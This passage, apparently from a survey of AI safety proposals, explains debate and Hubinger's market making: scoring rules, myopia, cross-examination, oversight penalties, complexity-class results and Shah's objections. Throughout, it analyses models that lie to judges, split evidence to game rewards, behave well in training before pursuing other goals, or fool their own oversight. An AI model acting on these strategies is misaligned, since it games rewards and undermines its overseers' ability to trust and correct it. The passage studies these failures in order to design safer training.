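Christiano described a more lenient arrangement that the team was working on in 2020. The debaters would settle a disputed sub-claim and then return to the original question with new arguments, instead of letting the sub-claim decide the whole debate. One of them might then see that it should concede. A debater who had made an untenable claim would still be penalized, on top of whatever it lost in the dispute over the sub-claim. An honest debater could therefore still win after being penalized for a mistake.

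Demski went further in a later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the one before it. If it does, the debater who made the new statement gains 1 point and the other loses 2. A debater who concedes scores 0, and points add up over the debate.

Suppose an opponent has just refuted a debater, who is considering a false rebuttal that would convince the judge for the moment. If the opponent will expose it with probability $r$, the expected gain is $1-2r$. This is negative when $r$ is above one half, in which case the debater should concede. If the debater lost only 1 point for a defeat, the expected gain would be $1-r$, and it would always be better to keep arguing, because the debate might end before anyone exposed the lie. Points already lost don't affect this choice. But in an ordinary debate with one winner, a debater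 caught in a lie has an incentive to keep lying, even for a small chance of winning.

This means giving up the zero-sum reward. Vojtech Kovarik, whose analysis Demski discusses, argued against that. He imagined a debater who sees a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if a confused judge means a draw, but keep quiet if it means that both debaters lose, in which case the judge never hears about the flaw.

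Demski's scoring has a related weakness. If a clever debater can always find a false rebuttal that convinces the judge, the opponent's safest course is to concede immediately, even to a lie. After a discussion with the researcher Rohin Shah, Demski added a note acknowledging that he hadn't given much of an argument for preferring this kind of scoring. His case for letting debaters withdraw with little penalty still has some merit, but the scheme works only if the judge usually recognizes a false rebuttal once someone has answered it.

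Binding can also make an honest debater look inconsistent when a term changes meaning for good reason. A commenter on the article by Barnes and colleagues gave the example of a symbol that stands for 2 in one step and 4 in another because the debater squared it in between. The commenter expected the context to make this clear. The debater can show the judge that context, but doing so uses up characters, and an opponent may quote the two values without it. Each frozen copy answers only for its own statement, so the honest debater can at least have both copies explain what they meant.

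Answers that a debater gives early, while it is still uncertain, are harder to handle. Suppose an honest debater says in round 1 that a claim is 70% likely, then learns something from its opponent and says 95% in round 4. A copy of the debater from round 1 will still say 70%. The scoring rule treats this fairly, because both figures were the debater's best estimate at the time. But the judge sees a number that has moved in a convenient direction, and a dishonest debater who adjusts its story to suit the argument would look the same. The honest debater can name the statement that changed its mind, but the judge has to decide whether that statement justifies the change, which may be as hard as the original question.

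## Paying for a change in the judge's belief

Commitment rules can penalize a debater for honestly changing its mind. Another group of proposals rewards arguers more when their arguments change what the judge believes or will come to believe, without limiting what anyone may say later. An evasive answer then earns no reward, because it doesn't change the judge's beliefs.

The main proposal of this kind for AI is Hubinger's market making. It has two simpler precursors, one based on bets and the other on payments for changing someone's mind.

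### Betting on what the judge will conclude

Christiano proposed letting people who disagree bet on which of them a judge would side with after hearing both. Suppose Alice argues that raising the minimum wage is a cheap way to fight poverty, and Bob argues that it isn't. If Bob refuses to bet, the judge can rule for Alice without hearing the argument.

If Alice and Bob are both confident, the judge can profit from their disagreement. Say each thinks they have a two-thirds chance of winning, so each will risk $2 to gain $1. The judge takes both bets, pays the winner $1, collects $2 from the loser and keeps $1 whatever the verdict. The judge then raises the stakes until one side backs down or the profit is worth the judge's time. A judge who wants $50 for hearing the case needs Alice and Bob to risk $100 each. Low stakes aren't enough, because Alice might risk ten cents to win one cent just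 for the chance to persuade the judge.

Alice and Bob can bet on smaller claims in the same way. If Alice summarizes a study and Bob offers a different summary, they bet on which one the judge would find more helpful. The judge hears the dispute only if the stakes justify it, and otherwise uses the odds to estimate what they would have believed. Christiano suggested replacing dollars with points that stand for minutes of the judge's attention. An arguer who runs out of points can't make any more claims. To limit the effect of luck, an arguer facing $N$ similar claims should stake at most about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the total on each, or a tenth for 100 claims.

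To deal with ambiguous words, the scheme also requires the judge to read each claim as they would have read it at the start, though they may use facts learned during the argument. If Bob says that an algorithm is "efficient", he can't win by explaining later that the word has a technical meaning, unless the judge would have understood it that way from the start. In cross-examination, by contrast, the speaker decides what the word means. The rule wouldn't settle the iceberg debate, because the judge may never have had a definite idea of what "displacement" included.

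Like recursion payments, these bets require an arguer to risk something to get the judge's attention. But the bets are on the judge's opinion, so an arguer who knows how to fool the judge can bet on doing so.

### Paying an informant for every change of mind

Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* considers a listener who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from an informant they don't trust. The listener can check that each piece of evidence is real, but the informant chooses which pieces to show and could probably make a case for either answer.

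Grace's solution is to pay the informant every time the listener changes their mind within a set period. If the listener were about to end with the wrong answer, the informant could show them the remaining evidence and collect one more payment. So the most profitable strategy should leave the listener with the right answer, though perhaps without all the evidence. The informant doesn't need to share the listener's values, or even understand them, so Grace thinks the scheme also works for questions about what someone ought to do.

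The listener could cheat by never admitting to a change of mind. Grace suggests that the listener commit to acting on their stated belief when the period ends, or to betting on it. A listener who hid a change would then have to act or bet on a belief they no longer hold.

A bigger problem is that the scheme rewards misleading the listener. If the listener already has the right answer, an honest informant earns nothing, while one who misleads the listener and then corrects the error earns two payments. The same problem arises when the payment depends on how far a probability moves. Moving the listener from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4. Moving them down to 0.1 first earns 0.4 on the way down and 0.8 on the way up, or 1.2 in total, for the same final belief. If the period ends before the second move, the listener is left at 0.1.

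Christiano eventually rejected Grace's scheme for a related reason, as Hubinger recounts in *AI safety via market making*. An informant who plans ahead can split the evidence into smaller and smaller pieces to collect more payments.

### Payments that ignore the route

Prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of future events, already have a way to avoid paying for detours. The economist Robin Hanson designed market scoring rules, which he set out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). Each trader replaces the current probability with a new one and receives the difference between the two scores once the outcome is known. With the logarithmic rule, moving a probability from $p$ to $p'$ pays

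$$\ln p' - \ln p \quad\text{if the claim is true,}\qquad \ln(1-p') - \ln(1-p)\quad\text{if it is false.}$$

When one trader makes several moves in a row, the intermediate terms cancel, so the trader's total payment depends only on the starting probability, the final probability and the outcome.

| Route | Pay for movement | Scoring rule, claim true | Scoring rule, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.59 | -1.61 |
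| 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.59 | -1.61 |

The cancellation also limits the cost of running the market. If the probability starts at 0.5, the operator pays traders a combined total of at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, per unit of stake, however often they trade. An automated market maker can apply the rule by always offering to buy and sell at the current price, so a trader doesn't have to find someone who wants the opposite bet. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) describes Hanson's rules as the usual choice for companies that run such markets.

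But a scoring rule needs an outcome, and most questions people would want to settle by debate never get one. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) discusses two substitutes. One is the last trader's report. The market has the same chance of ending after every report, and it scores the earlier reports against the final one. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, because each trader tries to predict the report of a successor who may know more. But the final report is still only a belief, and the traders may all share the same misconception.

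Hossain and colleagues propose settling the market with the evidence itself. In their main example, traders bet on which AI model is better at a task and submit test questions as evidence. The market closes after a fixed number of questions and picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more of them correctly. The odds also depend on a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right has an 88% chance of winning against one that gets 50. With 69 right, its chance would still be about 87%. Traders therefore gain little by hiding inconvenient questions, provided that the market needs many. But someone has to check the questions, and Hossain and colleagues mainly use a language model for this, which brings back the problem of a judge that traders can fool.

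Market making uses the judge's final belief in place of the outcome, but it doesn't use Hanson's rule to reward arguments. It still rewards them for moving the prediction of that belief.

### Hubinger's algorithm

For a yes-or-no question, Hubinger's proposal trains the market maker and the trader as follows:

1. The market maker reads the question and any arguments so far. It predicts the probability that the judge will give to "yes" at the end.
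2. The trader reads the same text and writes the argument that it expects to move the prediction furthest, in either direction. It can query the market maker while doing so.
3. The market maker reads the new argument and makes another prediction.
4. The trader and market maker repeat this until the prediction stops changing or they run out of rounds.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

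*From Competition to Coordination* treats the judge's prediction as settled once the last three are within 0.2 of each other, with a limit of ten predictions. This is a loose standard, since predictions of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 would meet it.

Both models receive a loss, a number that training tries to make small, for every round. The market maker's loss is smaller the better its prediction matches the judge's final belief. The trader's loss is smaller the further its argument moves the market maker's next prediction. If $p_t$ is the prediction before an argument, $p_{t+1}$ the one after it and $p^*$ the judge's final belief, a simple way to write these losses is

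$$L_{\text{maker}} = -p^*\ln p_t-(1-p^*)\ln(1-p_t),\qquad L_{\text{trader}}=-|p_{t+1}-p_t|.$$

Suppose an early market maker starts at 0.30 for the false claim that the bath with the air-bubble iceberg overflows. The trader argues that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes and so displaces more water, which raises the prediction to 0.70. In the next round, the trader points out that this argument counted only the ice, and that ice and air together displace 900 litres both before and after. This lowers the prediction to 0.10. Finally, the trader adds that moving the bubble to the top and popping it wouldn't change the iceberg's weight. The prediction falls to 0.05, and the judge agrees with that figure.

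| Prediction made | Value | Market maker's loss | Trader's reward for the argument just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any argument | 0.30 | 0.40 | |
| After the claim that the iceberg displaces more water | 0.70 | 1.16 | 0.40 |
| After the point about ice and air | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| After the point about weight | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The trader has earned 0.40 for a misleading argument and 0.60 for correcting it, just as an informant could under Grace's scheme. But the market maker now has a large loss because the misleading argument changed its prediction. If it is trained on many such debates, it should learn that the next argument usually exposes this trick and that the judge ends up near 0.05. It will then predict 0.05 from the start and stay there when the trick appears, so the trader will earn nothing from it.

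The main advantage of market making over rewarding changes in the judge's current belief is that a good market maker predicts the judge's final view, even if a bad argument briefly impresses the judge. The judge also has to state a belief only once, after reading everything.

*AI safety via market making* explains the trader's reward by comparing it to a bet on an event that the bettor can influence. Suppose shares that pay $1 if an event happens cost 25 cents. Someone who spends $1 on four shares and then raises the event's probability to 50% has shares worth $2, a profit of $1. They could instead spend $1 on shares that pay $1 if the event doesn't happen, which cost 75 cents each, and then make the event impossible, for a profit of about 33 cents. The profit grows with the distance the bettor moves the probability, although here moving it up earns three times as much as moving it down.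 In market making, the trader's reward is the same in both directions.

Real markets try to exclude people who can manipulate the outcome, but market making allows them because the outcome is the judge's belief and they manipulate it with arguments. If a well-informed trader could still find an argument that would change the judge's final view, the prediction would move. So a stable prediction should be close to what the judge would believe after hearing every argument that could sway them, including arguments nobody has made yet. Hubinger calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, meaning a view that further reflection wouldn't change. Critics have questioned whether training reaches such a point and whether the resulting belief would be true.

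### Why the trader has to be short-sighted

A trader that plans ahead can still profit from splitting up its evidence. Suppose it has five facts in favour of a claim and five against, and the market maker has none of them yet. Each favourable fact triples the odds that the claim is true, and each unfavourable fact cuts them to a third, so the ten facts together leave a prediction of 0.5 unchanged.

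If the trader alternates between favourable and unfavourable facts, the prediction goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and back five times. Each of the ten steps earns 0.25, for a total of 2.5. A trader that maximises only its current reward gives all five favourable facts at once, because that moves the prediction furthest, to 0.996. In the next round it gives the five unfavourable facts and brings the prediction back to 0.5. It earns about 0.99 in total, and the judge has seen all ten facts after two arguments.

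Hubinger calls this short-sightedness myopia. He and a coauthor, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, define one kind of it as having a time discount rate of zero. If an agent values a sequence of rewards at

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\cdots,$$

then $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to the next reward relative to the present one, and setting $\gamma=0$ leaves only $r_0$. In market making this has to hold for each step, so the trader shouldn't give up any reward for its present argument to earn more with a later one.

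A myopic trader can still mislead people. The one in the example moved the prediction to 0.996 before giving the other half of the evidence, and a judge who stopped reading there would have been badly wrong. To deal with this, the scheme has to give the trader enough rounds to reverse itself and train the market maker to expect the reversal.

The market maker has to be myopic too, because its predictions can affect what it is predicting. The trader reads them before choosing an argument, and the argument affects the judge. A market maker that planned ahead might therefore choose an early prediction that leads the trader to make the judge more certain, since a certain judge is easier to predict. Even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.69 if the judge ends at 0.5, but only 0.06 if the judge ends at 0.99. Hubinger wants the market maker to predict what the judge will believe without trying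 to influence it.

Ordinary debate also needs a form of myopia, though a weaker one. A debater may plan several moves ahead, but it shouldn't care about later debates. If it does, it might behave well throughout training so that people deploy it, and then pursue other goals. Hubinger expects single-step myopia to be easier to enforce, because an overseer should only need to detect whether a trader plans over several steps at all. For a debater, the overseer has to work out whether the planning extends beyond the end of the debate.

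This may be too optimistic for language models. Each step here is a whole written argument, and a model that writes a good argument probably plans ahead within it. The overseer would still need to check whether that planning extends into the next round.

Researchers have since developed training methods that reward this kind of short-sightedness. David Lindner of Google DeepMind told Filan about one called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It trains a model to choose each action according to whether a person thinks it is generally good, and ignores rewards from later steps. Such methods remove the incentive to plan across steps, but a model might still do so, and a single action could still fool the evaluator.

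### Keeping the market maker

After training, users discard the trader and keep the market maker, which can answer a question by predicting the judge's final belief without seeing any arguments. The trader is less useful because its goal keeps changing. Once the market maker's predictions account for an argument, the trader is no longer rewarded for it and has to find another.

In the simple version, the market maker outputs only a probability. Hubinger points out that a yes-or-no answer without an explanation might not be very useful, especially since some answers will be wrong. He therefore extends the method to open-ended questions by having the market maker assign a probability to every answer the judge might write. A language model can do this because it assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text.

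Suppose the question is what happens to the water in the first bath. The market maker might give 60% to "it stays level", 30% to "it rises" and 10% to "it falls". If the judge finally writes "it stays level", the market maker's loss is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51. If it had given that answer 90%, the loss would have been 0.11. The trader does well when its argument moves the market maker's probabilities far from their earlier values.

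A user could ask the market maker for an explanation as well as an answer, but it would predict the explanation the judge would write after hearing the arguments. That explanation could be clearer than a probability alone, but it would be no more reliable than the judge's understanding.

### Adding frozen copies and oversight

The iceberg example assumed that the trader could explain what was wrong with its earlier argument. When the trader knows something that the judge can't check, a lie may be harder to expose. To address this, Hubinger proposes cross-examination, in which every argument comes with a frozen copy of the trader. In later rounds, the trader can question the copy or inspect it with transparency tools for signs that it knew the argument was false.

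In debate the opponent would expose a lie, but here the trader has to expose its own. A myopic trader has no reason not to, since it keeps what it earned earlier. If exposing the lie makes the judge disregard it, the prediction moves a long way and the trader earns a large reward.

The market maker allows later exposure to discourage lying even by a trader that optimizes only for the present step. Once the market maker has learned that the trader always exposes such lies, it predicts that the judge will disregard them, so its prediction doesn't change when one appears. The trader then gets no reward for a lie even in the round in which it tells it. This only works for lies that the trader can reliably expose, which Hubinger hopes will be all of them.

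Cross-examination checks only the trader, but people will use the market maker. Hubinger therefore adds an oversight term to both models' losses that penalizes a model if it seems to be planning over several steps. The judge would need help to recognize such planning, so the market maker predicts what the judge would conclude about a model's behaviour after hearing the relevant arguments. To do this, the market maker must be trained on questions about oversight as well as ordinary ones.

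The market maker therefore helps to oversee itself. A market maker that had already become deceptive could predict that the judge would find nothing wrong. Hubinger proposes starting early, when the model is only beginning to plan ahead and can't yet hide it. This works only if the market maker becomes a competent overseer before it becomes a competent deceiver, which the proposal doesn't guarantee. The proposal also requires developers to train two models safely instead of one.

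### How it differs from debate between two sides

*Large Language Model Alignment*, a 2023 survey, treats market making as a variant of debate, but the trader's role is quite different from a debater's because the trader has no assigned position. It may argue for "yes" in one round and "no" in the next, and it does best by raising whatever the market maker has overlooked. It therefore has a reason to raise a decisive point immediately, even one that a debater in a two-sided debate would have a reason to hide because it counts against their own answer.

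The two methods also aim for slightly different final beliefs. Debate should find what a judge thinks after hearing the best case for the two most convincing answers, while market making should find what the judge thinks after hearing every potentially convincing argument for any answer. The difference is small for yes-or-no questions. But suppose a machine could have failed for five reasons. Two debaters might argue over the two most plausible ones and never mention the real cause, whereas a trader can earn a reward for introducing it.

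Hubinger concludes that market making's equilibrium should be at least as good as debate's. This assumes that the judge handles more arguments well. If the judge finds some false arguments more convincing than the truth, "every potentially convincing argument" includes those false ones. Hubinger acknowledges that market making shares this problem with debate. He also notes that researchers could add a separate overseer to ordinary debate, so he considers per-step myopia the most important safety advantage of his proposal.

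### Rewarding arguments with hindsight

The trader's reward depends on a prediction that may be wrong early in training. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, study rewards given only once more of the relevant information is available. They begin with the problem that a buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, and even then may lack the context to value it.

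In the Information Bazaar, an existing design, a language model inspects information on the buyer's behalf and decides what to buy. This deals with the first difficulty but not the second. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's recursive inspection protocol lets the inspecting model buy information about the offers it is considering. Another model may then buy information about the offers of that information, and so on to a fixed depth. The models decide on the deepest purchases first and keep everything they buy for later decisions.

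Keeping all the information matters, as one of their examples shows. A buyer has to choose between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Sellers offer the information that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. When the buyer considers these offers, another seller adds that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses this fact only to decide which of the first two pieces of information to buy, it can't inform the choice of food, and the safest choice is rice. A buyer who keeps the fact can choose boiled legumes, the best option.

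Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who hasn't yet seen any offers can't expect to do better with any other protocol that uses only information the buyer has paid for. The theorem assumes that the buyer draws the right conclusion from every piece of information, so a language model that misreads an offer could still make a bad purchase. The researchers have also built a working server for such a market.

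They propose a related reward for training AI systems, which they describe as generalizing market making beyond yes-or-no predictions. Copies of one model, all with the same knowledge, take turns providing information until the next copy expects to earn more by staying silent. A person then reviews all of the information and rewards each contribution by how much it improved the decision, minus the cost of providing it.

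Their figures for a misleading claim show why hindsight helps. Suppose a bridge has a 10% chance of needing repairs. A report of cracks raises this to 40%, but learning that the cracks are probably only in the paint lowers it to 20%. If we score beliefs with the logarithmic rule, use the final 20% in place of the outcome and ignore costs, the rewards are as follows.

| Information provided | Change in belief | Pay for movement | Pay in hindsight |
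|---|---|---|---|
| Report of cracks alone | 10% to 40% | 0.30 | -0.05 |
| Context about the paint, added later | 40% to 20% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Report and context together | 10% to 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Paying for how far the buyer's belief moves makes it most profitable to give the report without the context. If the payment is instead calculated with hindsight, giving the report alone loses money because it leaves the buyer further from their final belief than before. A copy that expects another to supply the context earns more by giving both together. The rewards for separate steps also add up to the reward for giving everything at once, as they would under Hanson's rule, so taking detours or splitting the information into small pieces earns nothing extra.

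Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that at equilibrium the first copy provides information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. Of the information that meets this condition, the first copy chooses whatever seems most valuable by itself. The researchers warn against fixing the number of copies in advance, because the game isn't zero-sum and a fixed group could therefore collude to raise its total reward. In an open-ended process, another copy can always join and expose the collusion.

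The mechanism can still suppress a correct answer that costs too much to defend. In an example by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a person prefers option 0, although option 1 is better. One piece of information supports option 1, another seems to refute it, and a third shows that the refutation is wrong. The first two cost little to provide, but the third costs 100 points, and the right choice is worth only 1 point more than the wrong one. No copy will pay that, so the first copy expects the refutation to stand and says nothing. The person keeps the wrong answer even though every copy knows the right one. The two researchers hope to prove that such losses can't exceed the cost of defending the truth, but even that guarantee would leave the person with the wrong answer when the truth costs this much to defend.

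## Does the market settle on the truth?

People who use a trained market maker see only its prediction, so they need a reason to believe it. Hubinger's proposal gives them one only if three things are true:

1. The prediction settles, because the trader runs out of arguments that would move it.
2. The settled prediction matches what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument.
3. That belief is correct.

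Commenters on *AI safety via market making* questioned all three. Rohin Shah raised most of the objections and discussed them with Hubinger, Demski, Barnes and another commenter, Wei Dai. They had no experimental results, so they reasoned from small examples.

### How much a judge can learn from a short transcript

Shah pointed out that the transcript has room for only a few arguments, so at best the market maker learns to predict what the judge would think after reading the most relevant ones. In practice the trader will pick the arguments that push hardest in one direction, which may not be the most relevant.

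Debate can do more within the same length limit. Its judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, and can accept an unchallenged claim because the opponent had a reason to attack it. In market making, the judge has to work out the right answer from the arguments, with no reason to trust the trader who wrote them.

Adding up the eight numbers from the earlier example took a debate judge three additions. A market-making judge can't accept the trader's claim that the last four numbers come to 31, and so has to do all seven additions. For a million numbers, the comparison is about twenty additions against 999,999. (Debate can't do much better than this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when an answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the number of bits the judge reads has to grow at least in proportion to $\log n$.)

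Shah therefore compared market making to NP and debate to PSPACE. For a problem in NP, somebody has to supply a proof short enough for the judge to check. If both methods use transcripts of the same length, market making should answer fewer questions. Longer transcripts would close the gap, but training would take more compute.

### Citing the market maker's own answers

Hubinger replied that the trader can cite the market maker's answers to smaller questions. In his scheme for sums, the judge listens to only two kinds of argument. For a list of one number, the trader may point out that the sum is that number. For a longer list, the trader may cite the market maker's most likely answers for the two halves and add them.

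Suppose the market maker gives 66 as the total of the eight numbers, but 33 for the first half and 31 for the second. The trader cites the answers for the two halves, the judge adds them and gets 64, and the market maker has to change its prediction.

If the market maker gives 33 for both halves, this argument no longer works against the 66. But the second half is also a separate question, and the trader can challenge its 33 by citing the answers for the pairs 14 and 3, and 8 and 6. If those answers are 17 and 14, they add up to 31, which refutes the 33. If they are 17 and 16, the trader can refute the 16 by citing the answers for the single numbers 8 and 6, which the judge can read off the list. A market maker that no argument can move must therefore be right about single numbers, then pairs, then fours, and finally the whole list.

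The judge now needs to do only one addition, however long the list is, which is an improvement on debate. But training must get the market maker to answer correctly for the list and all its parts, which means 15 questions for eight numbers and almost two million for a million numbers.

Hubinger then made a much larger claim in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, where he uses the same kind of induction to reach R, the class of all problems that some computer program can solve in a finite time, however long. The judge accepts two kinds of argument about a running program. If the next step ends the program, the trader may show that step. Otherwise, the trader may show the step and cite the market maker's answer for the state that follows.

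When one step remains, the judge can check it, so only the correct answer is safe from the trader. When two steps remain, the argument relies on an answer about a state with one step remaining, which must already be correct. The same reasoning extends to any finite number of steps.

A program's memory may grow too large for the judge to read. Hubinger deals with this by allowing pointers, which are references to other pieces of text that the judge can follow one item at a time. Without pointers, the trader has to describe the memory cell by cell, giving the step and position of each. The judge can still read these numbers if the program takes at most exponentially many steps, because writing down a step number near $2^{100}$ takes only about 100 binary digits. That version reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Hubinger's updated list, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*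 (2020), puts debate and market making in this order, from the smallest class to the largest:

| Method | Class it provably reaches | What a computer may use |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Polynomial memory |
| Market making | EXP | Exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Exponential time to check a solution |
| Market making with pointers | R | Any finite time |

The list makes market making's advantage look larger than it is. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* shows that the same technique also allows several other proposals to reach EXP, including amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult that model.

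Shah's main objection was that the judge has to trust the market maker's answers without being able to check them. During training, many of those answers will be wrong. The trader can cite a wrong answer, the judge will treat it as correct, and the market maker will then learn from the resulting verdict.

Barnes added that debate could probably reach R too if one assumed that debaters already answered every smaller question correctly. Hubinger answered that he had tried this induction for debate and it failed, because debate gives guarantees only for arguments short enough for a person to judge. He also said that his proof establishes that the smaller answers are correct, one level at a time, rather than assuming it.

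That is true of a market maker at the end of unlimited training. Barnes asked whether training rewards correct answers before then, when the market maker is right only some of the time. If it makes a new error in 0.1% of steps, a chain of 1,000 steps leading to an answer has about a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a chain of 10,000 steps has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Hubinger replied that his result concerns the training signal as the amount of data grows without limit, which leaves her question open for any real training run.

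A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued more broadly that no machine anyone can build will play the optimal strategies in these proofs, so safety arguments based on those strategies don't apply to real systems. Hubinger agreed with the gist but didn't think it was necessarily bad news. He took it to mean that researchers need guarantees that also hold when play isn't optimal.

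### Answers that support each other

The induction for sums works because every answer depends on answers about shorter lists. Shah showed what can happen when arguments don't lead to anything simpler. Suppose the market maker gives 2 as the answer to 8 − 5, and 8 as the answer to 2 + 5. Both answers are wrong, but the trader can use either one to justify the other, because 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8 are algebraically equivalent.

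The mistake is easy to see here, but Shah asked readers to imagine much longer equations, where a judge could check the algebra but not the totals. An argument of this kind would then defeat neither wrong answer.

To rule out circular reasoning, arguments have to lead to simpler cases until they reach one the judge can check. Hubinger believed that a judge could in theory insist on this for any claim a computer can settle. Shah replied that no real judge would manage it, and compared Hubinger's claim to saying that a person could in theory write down a reward function that captures everything they want.

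Demski was more hopeful. He thought the judge didn't have to reject every other kind of argument, as long as the inductive one was more convincing. If the trader has misled the judge with a subtraction, the trader can point out in the next round that the last number in the list is 12 and that the market maker gives 143 as the sum of the others, so the total is 155. A judge who knows that a half-trained market maker does better on shorter lists should prefer this argument. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to longer ones.

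But Demski admitted that the idea is less natural for questions that don't involve computation, and Shah said this had been his main point. For example, whether a law is fair may depend on what people deserve, but views about what people deserve may depend on which laws seem fair, so neither question is a simpler case of the other.

Shah also thought the problem might turn out not to matter. There are usually many ways to argue for a true answer, and a false answer has to hold up against all of them. In the example, anyone who counts up from 5 to 8 breaks the circle. He and Hubinger both wanted experiments on this.

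Amplification has the same weakness. In Shah's example, one person has to find 100 + 100 and asks a second person for 2 × 100. The second asks a third for 100 + 100, and the third answers 150. Nobody can see the questions asked earlier in the chain, so nobody notices that the first question has been repeated, and the wrong answer goes back to the first person.

Debate handles short circles better, because the transcript shows the whole argument and the opponent can point out that it has returned to where it started. A circle longer than the transcript is harder to expose. Shah hoped that such a circle would lead to a stalemate instead of a dishonest win, or that an honest debater could win by warning early that the debate was too short to settle the question. Demski didn't see why this should make anyone optimistic. Barnes thought recursion payments would deal with the longer circles, as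 they do with looping.

### Why the prediction may never settle

So far the judge has listened only to approved kinds of argument. If the trader can say other things, it has a reason to look for something that will change the prediction even when the prediction is correct.

Shah imagined a list of 100 numbers that add up to about 1,000, with a market maker that already predicts the right total. The trader says it picked two numbers at random and got 20 and 30, so the total should be about 25 × 100, or 2,500. In fact it chose two of the largest numbers. If this misleading argument shifts the judge's answer even slightly, the trader has a reason to make it.

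Hubinger replied that some later argument would undo the trick, so the market maker would learn to ignore it. Shah objected that this works only if the whole exchange fits in the transcript. Hubinger thought the trader could save space by citing the market maker's answer to a separate question, whether the judge should find the sampling argument convincing. The citation could replace a long rebuttal, but the judge would again have to trust an answer without being able to check it.

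#### The coin-flip example

Shah used coins to show that the trader can profit without lying. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins landed heads. The trader and the market maker can see all of them, but the judge sees only the coins the trader reveals, and the transcript has room for ten. The judge counts every unseen coin as half a head, so it starts with an estimate of 500 heads.

If the trader reveals a random coin in each round, the judge will see about six heads and finish near $6 + 990/2 = 501$. The market maker's best prediction is therefore 501, even though it can see that the true number is 600. The prediction rises by about 0.4 if the first coin is heads and falls by about 0.6 if it is tails. The trader earns about 0.48 per round on average.

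If the market maker gave 600 from the start and never moved, the trader would earn nothing. So a trader that learns from its rewards won't stay with a strategy that lets the market maker report the truth at once.

A trader that can choose its coins earns even more by favouring tails, which the market maker expects less often. This extra profit disappears only when heads and tails are equally likely to come next. At that point the best prediction is 500, whether the true number is 600 or 400.

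Shah accepted that the judge could solve this problem with the right strategy, and Hubinger's method for sums would presumably work for coins too. But Shah didn't think judges could find such a strategy for every question people might want to ask.

He suspected that the trouble would remain even if the transcript had room for every coin. The simplest case is one round with a single coin that landed heads. The judge answers 1 after seeing the coin and 0.5 otherwise. If the trader always reveals the coin, the market maker predicts 1 and the trader earns nothing. If the trader reveals it half the time, the market maker's best prediction is 0.75. Both of the judge's possible answers are 0.25 away from that prediction, so the trader earns 0.25 whether or not it reveals the coin.

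#### A stricter kind of myopia

Hubinger called the strategy of sometimes saying nothing "highly non-myopic". Although the trader is still maximizing its reward for the present step, silence increases that reward only because the trader's habits have affected what the market maker learned to predict. Hubinger wanted a trader that treats the market maker as fixed and chooses whatever moves the market maker's prediction furthest now.

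Hubinger compared this to a distinction between two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, while evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence for, which here includes how the market maker has learned to predict the trader. He wanted the causal kind partly because he thought a myopic model of the evidential kind could still be deceptive.

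His definition doesn't fully solve the one-coin case. Suppose the market maker has learned to predict 1. If the trader says nothing in the only round, the judge answers 0.5, and an accurate market maker has to lower its prediction to match. A trader that takes the market maker as it is therefore earns 0.5 by staying silent and nothing by revealing the coin.

The trader no longer gains by staying silent if there are more rounds to come, because the market maker can keep its prediction at 1, expecting the trader to reveal the coin later. So Hubinger's reply needs a procedure without a fixed last round, and he did intend to continue until the prediction settled. But a prediction that stays at 1 has already settled, and if the procedure stops there, the judge will answer 0.5 without ever having seen the coin.

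It is also unclear how to train such a trader. Hubinger suggested starting with policy gradients, a standard method that adjusts a model towards actions that earned a high reward, and rewarding each step separately. He said this would avoid pushing the trader away from strict myopia but would not by itself make the trader strictly myopic. He relied on oversight and on cross-examination with transparency tools to do that, and said nobody knew whether they would work.

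Shah thought the proposal would fail at this point. He guessed that in the coin example the market maker wouldn't converge on the truth even with unlimited data, model capacity and exploration. He expected that convergence could be proved for debate, because debate is a zero-sum game. Market making isn't a game in the usual sense, since the trader is optimized only for the current step, while its argument changes what it will face in the next. That makes it hard to say what training should converge to. Shah talked about writing a small program to test the coin example.

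Later experiments with language models don't answer this question. The tests in *From Competition to Coordination* assume that the trader acts in good faith, so they don't show what would happen with a trader trained to be unpredictable.

Hossain and colleagues designed an evidence market with a firmer guarantee. They prove that a trader who reports its true belief and submits all its evidence does almost as well as possible whatever the other traders do, so it gains little by trying to outguess them. But the proof assumes that traders may hide evidence but not fabricate it, and that each piece of evidence either supports an answer or refutes it. A trader in market making can write any argument, including the one about two numbers chosen at random.

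### When the judge settles on something false

Even a prediction that settles is only a forecast of the judge's opinion. Suppose the judge trusts random samples more than a chain of citations and still believes the total is 2,500 after hearing every rebuttal. The market maker should then predict 2,500, and further training won't correct it.

Hubinger had acknowledged in his proposal that market making shares this problem with debate. In the discussion, he said he still thought market making would probably reach a better outcome, but he didn't believe this very strongly.

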